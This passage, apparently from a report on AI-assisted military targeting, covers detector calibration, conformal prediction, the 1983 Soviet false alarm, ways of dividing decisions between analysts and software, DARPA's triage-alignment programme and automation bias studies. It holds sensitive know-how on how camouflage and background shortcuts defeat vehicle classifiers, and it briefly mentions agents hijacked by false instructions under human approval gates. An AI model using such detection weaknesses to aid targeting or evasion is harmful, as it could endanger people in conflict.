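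Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and engineers often correct this after training. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) compares several corrections on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Of the standard methods, temperature scaling worked best. It divides all the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which lowers the confidence without changing the top label. With only a tenth of the training images, changing one setting of another method reduced its calibration error from 30 percentage points to 6. Two teams could therefore calibrate the same detector and show an analyst different levels of confidence.

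A calibrated score can still be useless. Software that gave every vehicle in the example a 1 percent chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone tell launchers from other vehicles. Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector gives its flags a 32 percent chance of being right, and this is accurate in one province. If the army moves the detector to a province with a tenth as many launchers, about 5 percent of its flags will be right. The pictures may look the same in both provinces, so nothing on the screen would show that the 32 percent score is now too high.

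### Unfamiliar and deceptive objects

A classifier with no "unknown" label, like the sonar network, usually calculates its confidence by dividing 100 percent among its labels. A mobile crane may therefore score high as a launcher because it looks much more like a launcher than like a tank. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured the effect on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. A standard classifier wrongly accepted 16 percent of the unknown species as known. It accepted 44 percent of the unknown birds to which it gave a confidence of at least 90 percent. A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would miss these errors.

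Better image models may not stop a system from mistaking unknown classes for known ones. In one of the paper's comparisons, stronger features raised accuracy on known classes from 10 to 50 percent, but false acceptance of high-confidence unknowns also rose, from 48 to 87 percent.

The results on radar images of vehicles are more directly relevant and rather worrying. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR, and it identified 99 percent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network again. It still got 73 percent right from a thin frame of background, when guessing would have scored 10 percent, because it had learned which patches of ground went with which vehicles.

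That shortcut fails when the background changes. On a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network trained on two simple scenes recognised 97 percent of vehicles in new images of those scenes but only 23 percent in more cluttered scenes. When Shaya hid the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose to 31 percent. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied even more on the background.

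Accuracy also fell as the angle at which the radar looks down moved further from the angles in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

In a real reference library, most vehicles will have images from a given angle and a few will not. Shaya reproduced this by leaving out the images of ten vehicle types at the test angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised only 9 percent of the missing types, compared with 22 percent when no type had images at that angle. It labelled almost 90 percent of them as one of the vehicles it did have. It identified 69 percent of the vehicles in the library correctly, so a user would have had some reason to trust it.

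Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels and did not report their confidence scores. The proposed remedy would take little effort because the operator always knows the radar's angle. Software can compare it with the angles in the library and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This check could work where a confidence score does not, probably because it uses information from outside the classifier.

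An enemy will also try to make its equipment look unfamiliar. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It performed much worse on camouflaged vehicles. Most were close to the camera and clearly visible, but the types were hard to tell apart once branches or nets covered the turret and barrel. The team then used image generators to add camouflage to the training pictures. This raised detection quality, measured on a 100-point scale, by 20 points for foliage and 14 for netting, but only 4 for special covers that hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. An army can therefore prepare for disguises it expects, but less well for those it has few pictures of.

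Researchers have tried to measure a classifier's uncertainty more directly than through its own score. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, run the same image through a network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and treat disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) instead alters the image and measures how much the answers differ from the original one. Both methods can reveal an answer that changes easily, but they offer little protection against a good decoy, which may look like a launcher in every run and every altered image.

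A single uncertainty score also lumps different problems together. Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, point out that detectors on drones often confuse unknown aircraft with background clutter because one score has to cover both. A pilot can ignore clutter but not an unknown aircraft. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) separately estimates the risks of accepting an unknown object, mislabelling a known one, and rejecting a known one. Separate estimates are closer to what a commander needs because these errors have different consequences.

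### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any classifier. Suppose engineers want the set to contain the right label at least 90 percent of the time, and have 99 labelled images that the classifier did not see in training.

1. For each image, they take the probability the classifier gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly on that image.
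2. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new image, they keep every label with a probability of at least 0.15 (1 − 0.85). If the classifier gives 55 percent to "launcher", 30 percent to "lorry", 10 percent to "crane" and 5 percent to "bus", the set is "launcher or lorry".

The guarantee comes from how the results rank. If the new image is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely, then its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the general rule for N old cases and a tolerated miss rate of ε, which is to take the result in place (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

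For an analyst, a conformal prediction set such as "launcher or lorry" is more honest than "launcher, 55 percent", and it shows which possibilities the next sensor has to tell apart. But the method only guarantees how often its sets contain the right label on average, over all objects. If 1 percent of the vehicles are launchers, the sets could leave out "launcher" for every one of them and still be right 99 percent of the time. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found a milder version of this problem in pictures of skin conditions. The method met its overall target, but its sets contained the right label more often than promised for harmless moles and less often than promised for every other condition, including melanoma.

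*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test in which a tenth of the images came from a corrupted set. Standard conformal prediction reached 90 percent coverage overall but fell short on the images where the classifier was least reliable, which is where an analyst most needs the warning.

The method is also of limited use when there are only two labels. With "hostile" and "not hostile", a system can meet a 90 percent target by answering "either" nine times out of ten and being wrong the tenth time. Mehrtens and colleagues warn against treating a set with one label as safe, because the guarantee does not apply to such sets separately. Objects that the detector misses get no set at all. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some conformal methods for object detection count only detected objects, so a missed launcher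 does not lower the reported coverage.

War breaks the assumption of exchangeability. The old images come from exercises or last month's fighting, and since then the enemy has repainted its vehicles, built decoys and moved into the woods. In the medical tests, the guarantee failed on slides from other clinics and when the mix of healthy and diseased tissue changed, even though nobody in those clinics was trying to deceive the software.

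*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) found that a guarantee calibrated on synthetic images of a spacecraft did not hold for real ones, and that users could not tell this from the output. Calibrating on synthetic images altered to look real reduced these undetected failures to a few percent of the test images.

Exchangeability can hold approximately, though. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) describes a system that reached 90.6 percent coverage, against a target of 90 percent, on a previously unseen flight, although its data did not strictly meet the condition. The calibration data came from similar flights, and the tanker was not disguised. This is only one flight, but it suggests that the method can still work after small changes. For larger changes, Mehrtens and colleagues restored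 the guarantee with 1,000 newly labelled images from the new clinics. In war, somebody has to find out what each object really was before labelling it, and by then the enemy may have changed its methods again.

### What the object is and what its crew will do

More images can settle whether a vehicle is a launcher but, as with the aircraft approaching the ship, they can't show what its crew intends. Suppose data from two sensors give a 96 percent probability that the vehicle is a launcher, and intelligence officers think there is a 10 percent chance that a launcher in this position will fire today. The chance of an attack from this vehicle is then 9.6 percent. Confirming that it is a launcher would raise that chance only to 10 percent, so a commander worried about an attack should spend the next hour trying to learn the enemy's orders rather than getting another image.

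Nobody can check whether the 10 percent score for intent is calibrated, because testers cannot observe a thousand comparable crises and count how many ended in an attack, as they can photograph a thousand launchers and count a detector's errors. CSET suggests that where data about war is scarce, traditional intelligence work may be more valuable than an AI prediction, because it can draw on a richer understanding of the context. Intent can also change in response to the other side. A radio warning may turn an aircraft away, and a missile crew that switches on its radar may provoke the attack it feared.

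How much a launcher crew's intent matters depends on the situation. In open war, the launcher may be a lawful target whatever the crew is planning. In a tense peace, the decision to strike depends almost entirely on intent, and a display that shows "launcher, 96 percent" in red can make it look as if intent has been established, when the figure is only the system's confidence that the object is a launcher.

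### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when a computer reported the launch of an American missile. Within minutes it reported several more and changed its warning to a missile attack. Petrov said thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that the system had reported five launches and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".

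The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But operators could also see the satellite picture, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported a false alarm. He had three further reasons, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the most careful account of the case: a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles, and the system was new and known to raise false alarms.

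This reasoning follows Bayes' rule, and invented numbers can illustrate how strong it was. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In 100,000 nights, there would be one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so the probability that an alarm was real would be about 1 percent. If only one real attack in fifty would start with so few missiles, while most false alarms would show a few, the probability falls to about 1 in 5,000. If a real launch would also be missing from the satellite picture one time in five, the probability falls further, to about 1 in 25,000.

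The four later launch alerts added much less evidence than they seemed to, because they came from the same system as the first. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting, and the same lighting could cause all five false alerts. Petrov told the BBC that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that such a strong and clear result made him suspicious. If all those checks processed the same misleading signal, passing them meant little. The crew may have found no fault because the equipment was working normally on an input its designers had not prepared for.

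The absence of missiles on ground radar is weaker evidence of a false alarm than some accounts suggest. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars showed nothing unusual, but also that they would have detected incoming missiles only some minutes later. Until then, they would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming.

Petrov felt far less certain than the calculation implies he should have. He put the odds at 50-50 and said that he relaxed only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. To reach even odds from the evidence above, he would have had to start the night believing there was a 20 percent chance of war. He may have trusted the evidence less than is assumed here, or the 50-50 figure, which he recalled thirty years later, may describe how the night felt rather than an estimate he made at the time.

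Contrary to the popular account, one man's refusal to pass on a warning probably did not prevent a nuclear war. Podvig finds that the system had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. There is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it, and other officers would probably have recognised it as false. Even if the leadership had believed it, the likely next step was a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to go out but did not order a launch.

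Soviet plans also made waiting less risky. The leadership expected to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory had confirmed an attack, and enough missiles would survive for that. If the plan had been to launch on warning alone, waiting would have been far riskier and the pressure to trust the computer far greater. Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launch on warning since 2020, though Podvig doubts that actual procedures have changed much.

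False alarms were also fairly common. In January 1978, a commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran the computer in training mode without telling headquarters. A warning of an apparent Chinese attack reached the General Staff and was called off about seven minutes before the projected impact. According to the National Security Archive, American warning centres had a similar scare in November 1979, reportedly because someone had loaded an exercise tape. Officers learned to doubt their equipment, and Podvig says its poor reputation helped reduce the danger. The same doubt could have led them to dismiss a real attack, particularly one that began with a few missiles aimed at the command centres.

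If the system had been more reliable and had raised a false alarm on only one night in 100,000, the first alarm would have meant a 50 percent chance of war instead of 1 percent. Officers would have been right to take it more seriously, but they would also have found it much harder to recognise the rare false alarm.

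## Ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine

In 1983 the Soviet computer raised the alarm and people decided whether to believe it. Armed forces can divide a decision in other ways, which produce very different numbers of false alarms and misses even with the same software and the same officer.

### The main arrangements

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in one day and 100 of them are missile launchers. The software flags 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles. On its own it would miss 10 launchers and raise 45 false alarms. An analyst looking at the pictures has the same error rates. Assume for now that the two make their mistakes independently, so the analyst is no more likely to misjudge a vehicle the software got wrong than any other.

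| Arrangement | False alarms | Misses | Vehicles a person examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts alone | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| A person must approve each flag | 2 | 19 | 135 |
| Software proceeds unless vetoed, and the person reaches a third of the flags in time | 31 | 13 | 45 |
| Software hands over 200 hard cases | 19 | 4 | 200 |
| Both judge every vehicle, and both must say "launcher" | 2 | 19 | 1,000 |
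| Both judge every vehicle, and one "launcher" is enough | 88 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Both judge every vehicle, and a second person settles disagreements | 7 | 3 | 1,000, about 104 of them twice |
| Two people must approve each flag | 0 | 27 | 135, about 83 of them twice |

A person who approves each flag removes nearly all the false alarms but also mistakenly rejects 9 of the 90 correct flags, and cannot recover a launcher the software missed. Every strike has to wait for approval. With a veto, the strike goes ahead on any flag the person doesn't review in time. When flags arrive too fast, the queue gets longer under an approval rule, while more wrong strikes go through under a veto.

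If the analyst and the machine must both label a vehicle a launcher, separate judgement gives the same result as approval and takes seven times as many looks. It is still worth considering because an analyst who sees the flag first may be influenced by it, and then the figures for approval no longer hold. A version that takes fewer looks would mix the flagged vehicles with some unflagged ones and show the analyst all of them unmarked.

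*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compares the two ways of combining separate judgements from a person and a machine. Requiring both judgements to be positive can improve accuracy when the event to be detected is rare, because most errors would otherwise be false alarms. Accepting a positive judgement from either one can work better when the event is common. Nuclear attacks are extremely rare, which favours requiring both, though missing one could also be catastrophic.

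A second human approver removes the last false alarms but raises the misses to 27. If the second person just follows the first, the errors don't change and the decision takes longer.

### When the software should hand a case over

Deferral is the only arrangement in the table that reduces both false alarms and misses while sparing people from reviewing most cases, because the software chooses which cases they see. The figures assume that the 200 hard cases include 35 of the software's 45 false alarms and 20 launchers, 8 of which the software would have missed. They also assume that the analyst does as well on these cases as on any others, which is optimistic. If the analyst finds only 70 percent of these launchers and wrongly flags 15 percent of the other hard cases, the totals are 37 false alarms and 8 misses. That is hardly better than the software alone, and it still requires the analyst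 to review 200 cases.

The software should hand over a case when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the delay

The expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 10 units, the software has a 12 percent chance of making one, and an analyst with a second picture has a 4 percent chance. The expected loss is 1.2 for the software and 0.4 for the analyst. If waiting for the analyst adds 0.5, because the launcher may drive off, the total for handing over is 0.9 and the software should hand over the case. If the launcher's engine is already running and waiting adds 1, the total is 1.4 and the software should keep the case.

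Software may be poor at judging when a person's help is worth the wait. In experiments by Kiyani and colleagues, a language model that decided for itself when to ask for help asked far more often than their method did, yet missed about as many cases where help would have improved the answer. Needless requests are harmful in a command post because a longer queue makes delay more damaging and probably raises the analyst's error rate. A sensible threshold for asking would therefore rise with the number of cases already waiting.

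Deferral is a problem for critical decisions because no person judges the cases the software keeps. A force that wants a human to share in every strike decision cannot use deferral to decide strikes. It can let the software dismiss obvious farm lorries and pass everything else to a person, but the software will then also dismiss a launcher that looks like a farm lorry, and no person will have checked it.

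Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose that the AI's authority should rise and fall during a mission. In their model, trust and a shared picture of the situation raise it, and uncertainty lowers it. They simulated an hour of planning for a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The AI's authority rose gradually for the first half hour, then trust collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority. The simulation used no human data, so it can't show how real staff would behave, but it suggests a plausible risk that people who have gradually handed work to the software could get all of it back when the situation is most confusing.

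### What a reviewer catches

Most military systems that keep a person in the decision use approval, which reduces errors only if the reviewer catches them. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations to strike and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the wrong ones lets 10 through, or 1 percent of all recommendations. If the software's advice sways the reviewer, who then catches only 30 percent, 35 get through, or 3.5 percent. The software's error rate is 5 percent in both cases, and the records would contain a human approval for every strike.

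The reviewer will also reject some good recommendations. If the careful reviewer rejects 4 percent of the 950 correct ones, 38 opportunities are lost. Together with the 10 wrong strikes, this makes 48 errors, compared with 50 without any review.

Review is more useful than those counts suggest, because a wrong strike may do more harm than a missed opportunity. If it is nine times as bad, the loss is 450 without review (50 × 9) and 128 with the careful reviewer (10 × 9 + 38). With the swayed reviewer, the loss is about 325 if that reviewer rejects only 1 percent of the good recommendations. Even weak review therefore helps, though it reduces the loss by less than half as much as careful review does.

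In air defence, where a missed attacker may kill as many people as a wrong shot, the careful reviewer reduces the loss only from 50 to 48. The delay could easily increase the loss by more than that. The case for requiring approval is much stronger for striking a bridge than for shooting down a missile 30 seconds away.

### Why the two must make different mistakes

The reviewer's 80 percent catch rate depends on which mistakes the software makes and on whether the reviewer would have made them too.

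Suppose a person and a machine each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. The correlation between their errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both always get the same questions wrong.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | The two disagree | Wrong answers among those they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

When a person and a machine make more of the same mistakes, they disagree less often and appear to be working better together, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A commander who knows only that the analysts agree with the software 91 percent of the time cannot tell whether the analysts are a good check on it.

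A person and a machine make some of the same mistakes when they use the same information. Databases that still listed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its old address misled the planners, and would have misled a targeting program too. A reviewer who can phone someone in the city might catch that error, even with less training than the software's designers expected. Seeing the machine's advice can also lead the reviewer to adopt its mistakes.

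Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a limit on the correlation between two decision-makers' errors, above which no rule that combines their answers and stated confidence can beat the better of the two. In their example, two radiologists are each right 75 percent of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors correlate at 0.8, combining their answers probably cannot help, but at 0.4 it can. The limit is lower when there are more possible answers. It was about 0.2 on a set of photographs with 16 categories, which is discouraging for tasks such as telling 16 types of vehicle apart.

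The formula is approximate and applies only to combining finished answers. Two people who talk can reach an answer neither had at the start, and an analyst who asks the software for a different picture may do the same.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

Experiments usually find that people do better with AI than without it, but that the pair does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. The pairs outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the pair fell short of the better performer by about a third of a standard deviation (0.35). The group's 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different papers, and it found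 the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

The effect of pairing a person with an AI varies widely around the average, depending on which of them is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the pair beat both of its members by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that pairing reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in content creation, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect. Targeting is a decision task, and the software is already better at parts of it, so these results suggest that adding a person will often lower accuracy.

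Campagner and colleagues explain when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, assuming the pair keeps any answer that both gave. The pair does better than the AI alone only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI. It does better than the person alone only if the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the person gives way.

Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven medical studies in which clinicians first made a diagnosis, then saw an AI's answer, and then decided. In three studies, the clinicians and AI did better together than either did alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians failed the test on overruling it. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which people may no longer pick out the cases where a much stronger AI is wrong. In two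 of the successes, with gains of about 1.5 and 3 percent, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. The third success had a gain of 9 percent, but involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies.

The 50 percent test counts all errors equally, so a commander should not apply it directly. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, stopping a recommended strike is worthwhile whenever the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 10 percent. A reviewer who was right in only one veto out of five would make the pair less accurate but still do more good than harm. The experiments mostly measure accuracy, speed or quality, so they probably understate the value of a human veto over strikes. They also provide little evidence about how much to trust a person who wants to strike when the software advises against it.

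In the 2026 data, pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In targeting, software would search the images and measure positions, while people would find out who is inside a building. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this association may have other causes. AI agents also did the study's searching and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each step. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one headquarters.

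### Who should break a disagreement

If the person always has the final say, the software can never force a strike, which is what most people want from human control. But the software also cannot stop a strike, so an officer can hit a building even when the software reports a school there. A better rule for planned strikes would let either the officer or the software stop an attack, so that neither could start one alone. The officer would need a second person's agreement to overrule the warning about the school.

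The rule works only if holding fire is the safer choice. It might not be for the ship with an unidentified aircraft approaching, and five minutes leaves little time to argue. The crew has to decide in advance who prevails in a disagreement, and the answer may be different in peacetime and in battle.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that when two judges each give well-calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for turning these into one yes or no will in some situations do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. The result still allows an arrangement in which one judge normally decides and the other intervenes only against obvious errors. This is roughly how a reviewer works who usually accepts the software's identification of vehicles but stops a strike on seeing a playground.

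The software's confidence can help settle a disagreement if it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence did this. When the separation was better, people who received the advice were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment. Confidence can be well calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly.

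A third judge is often the most practical choice. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and a machine decide independently, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. The study tested this on six datasets, none of them military, covering medical diagnosis, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. In the road example, it gives 7 false alarms and 3 misses, a far lower total than approval gives.

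Much of that benefit would disappear if the second person knew what the first had said, particularly if the first had a higher rank. The second person should see the evidence but not the first person's answer or the machine's. If there is time, taking a new picture is better still, because it may provide new information.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

All of these arrangements assume there is a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. There may be no right answer when a medic has two badly wounded soldiers and one seat in the helicopter. Experienced medics disagree about such cases, so testers cannot count the software's errors. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment to find another basis for trusting software with these decisions.

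In its call for proposals, *In the Moment*, DARPA asks for algorithms that can take over triage decisions with no human in or on the loop, and rules out approaches that need a person to make the difficult choices. One example is software for field hospitals that decides as the senior surgeon would. The surgeon would answer questions beforehand and remain responsible, but would not review each case.

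The method judges software by how closely it resembles trusted medics, not by whether its answers are correct. Researchers give the medics hard choices and use their answers to measure a few attributes, such as how much weight a medic gives to treating soldiers from the same unit. The software answers the same kinds of question, and an alignment score, typically from 0 to 1, measures how closely its attributes match the medics'. DARPA expected the group of trusted medics in each evaluation to be small, perhaps three to five people, and did not require them to agree with one another.

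DARPA chose Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms, and another company, CACI, to run the evaluation (DARPA, 2023). Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes software in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. The software then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. Suppose the target is a medic who scores 0.3 for favouring their own unit. If the model rates "treat the soldier from our unit first" at 0.9 and "treat the other soldier first" at 0.2, the software picks the second. Anyone can inspect the ratings, but they are still a language model's estimates of what each option expresses.

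In the planned test, medical staff read the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm that ignores the attributes, and an experienced human, without knowing which is which. They then choose whom they would rather delegate to. DARPA wanted them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline in 60 percent of choices in the first phase and 85 percent in the second. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes these targets as the share of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be a much stronger claim, because someone who prefers one algorithm to another may not want either to decide.

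The programme has reached the higher figure. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report that 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, chose the aligned algorithm over the baseline 85 percent of the time when they had to pick one. When they rated their trust in each decision-maker separately, the correlation with alignment was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust.

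An earlier pilot suggests a reason for caution about such trust. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, showed an AI's triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant, even though participants had little idea whether their own choices were good. Leaving out the AI's explanations seemed to lower trust, but the effect could have been chance.

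British and American scientists ran similar trials with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, reports in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* that the medics judged a lead medic whose priorities either matched theirs or did not, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl published no results with the announcement. Hiding the AI is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, but it doesn't test whether medics would hand patients to something they knew was a machine.

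Some of the attributes are also uncomfortable, such as how far a medic favours their own unit and how far a patient's blame for the situation counts against them. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. In the British scenario about unit loyalty, the injuries were comparable, so medical need did not determine whom to treat first. But software that copies a medic's preferences could also apply them when one patient's need is more urgent.

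In the Moment's aim also conflicts with that of the research on complementary mistakes. Software that decides as the surgeon would can stand in for a surgeon who is absent, but it gives a poor second opinion when the surgeon is present. The two aims are compatible only if the software shares the surgeon's priorities but forms its own view of the facts, such as which patient is bleeding internally. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate has to weigh shared values against the agent's accuracy and the actions open to it. Software with the right priorities can still send the wrong patient to the helicopter if it misreads the vital signs.

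In April 2025 the programme entered its second phase and, according to Kitware, moved from triage to cybersecurity. DARPA had planned to go on to mass-casualty events.

### Approval gates in agent systems

Newer proposals give the software much more of the preparatory work and keep one mandatory human check at the end. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Brazil's armed forces in which a coordinating agent splits an officer's request into parts and passes them to specialised agents. These consult databases and sensors, assess the threat and propose countermeasures. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect a weapon, and is shown the chain of evidence behind it. The design is conceptual and nobody has tested it.

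Such a gate guarantees that a person acts before the weapon is used, which is a safeguard against an agent that malfunctions or that an enemy has hijacked with false instructions. The person may still not exercise judgment. As with simpler targeting aids, the software has already narrowed the options, and the evidence chain contains only what the agents found relevant. An officer given a single well-argued package and an "approve" button is in the same position as the swayed reviewer.

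Braga and colleagues sensibly propose to measure how often people override the system and how long approval takes. But they list both as burdens of human oversight. A team that tries to reduce those burdens would push officers to approve faster and override the system less, which is the easiest way to turn approval into a formality.

The approval gate would come closer to shared judgement if the officer had to record a view of what the object is and whether it is hostile before seeing the recommendation. The system could then compare two separate opinions and send disagreements to someone else. This extra step would slow every approval, including the large majority in which the agents were right, and commanders who bought the system for its speed would be tempted to switch the step off.

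## Why people trust a recommendation too much or too little

An officer who has to approve a strike can misjudge the software in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following the software against other evidence. For example, the officer might approve a strike on an object the software labels a launcher when the picture plainly shows a lorry carrying timber. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output because it comes from a machine, even when it is more reliable than a person's judgement. For example, an officer who stopped an earlier strike because an analyst reported a school next to the target might ignore the same report from the software.

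*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for CSET, divides the errors that automation bias causes into errors of commission and errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst who looks only at the parts of a satellite image that the system has marked risks an error of omission.

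People can make either error without time pressure. One of the study's examples is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Managers had plenty of time to ask whether hundreds of these people had really stolen money, but they still believed the software.

### Measuring misplaced trust

Researchers usually ask participants for an answer, show them a recommendation and then let them change their minds. Suppose an officer identifies 100 aircraft and the software disagrees about 25 of them. The officer is right about 10 of the 25 and the software is right about the other 15. If the officer switches to the software's answer on 4 of the 10, the rate of following wrong advice is 40 percent. If the officer keeps the original answer on 6 of the 15, the rate of rejecting correct advice is also 40 percent. Both rates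 exclude the 75 aircraft on which the officer and the software agreed.

An officer can score well on one of these measures by doing badly on the other. One who never changes an answer never follows wrong advice, but also rejects every correction. Officers may also reject advice because they are confident in their first answer, not because they distrust machines. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to give some participants the same advice from a human. If people reject it just as often, they are reluctant to take advice in general.

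### The nine-country study

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used this method with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They collected the data in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

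In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Chance determined which adviser participants got, how the instructions described it and whether its advice was right. About half of the advice was therefore wrong, even when it came from an "extensively tested" adviser.

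People changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. For AI advice, the rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with some, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

The result is suggestive, but it concerns changes of mind, which could be corrections or mistakes. The low figure for the most experienced people is also the least certain part of the curve, because the average background score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

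Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. People were most willing to follow a fully trained human, but if the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI.

### The West Point experiment

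The participants in that study were ordinary adults, and soldiers might behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 data who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

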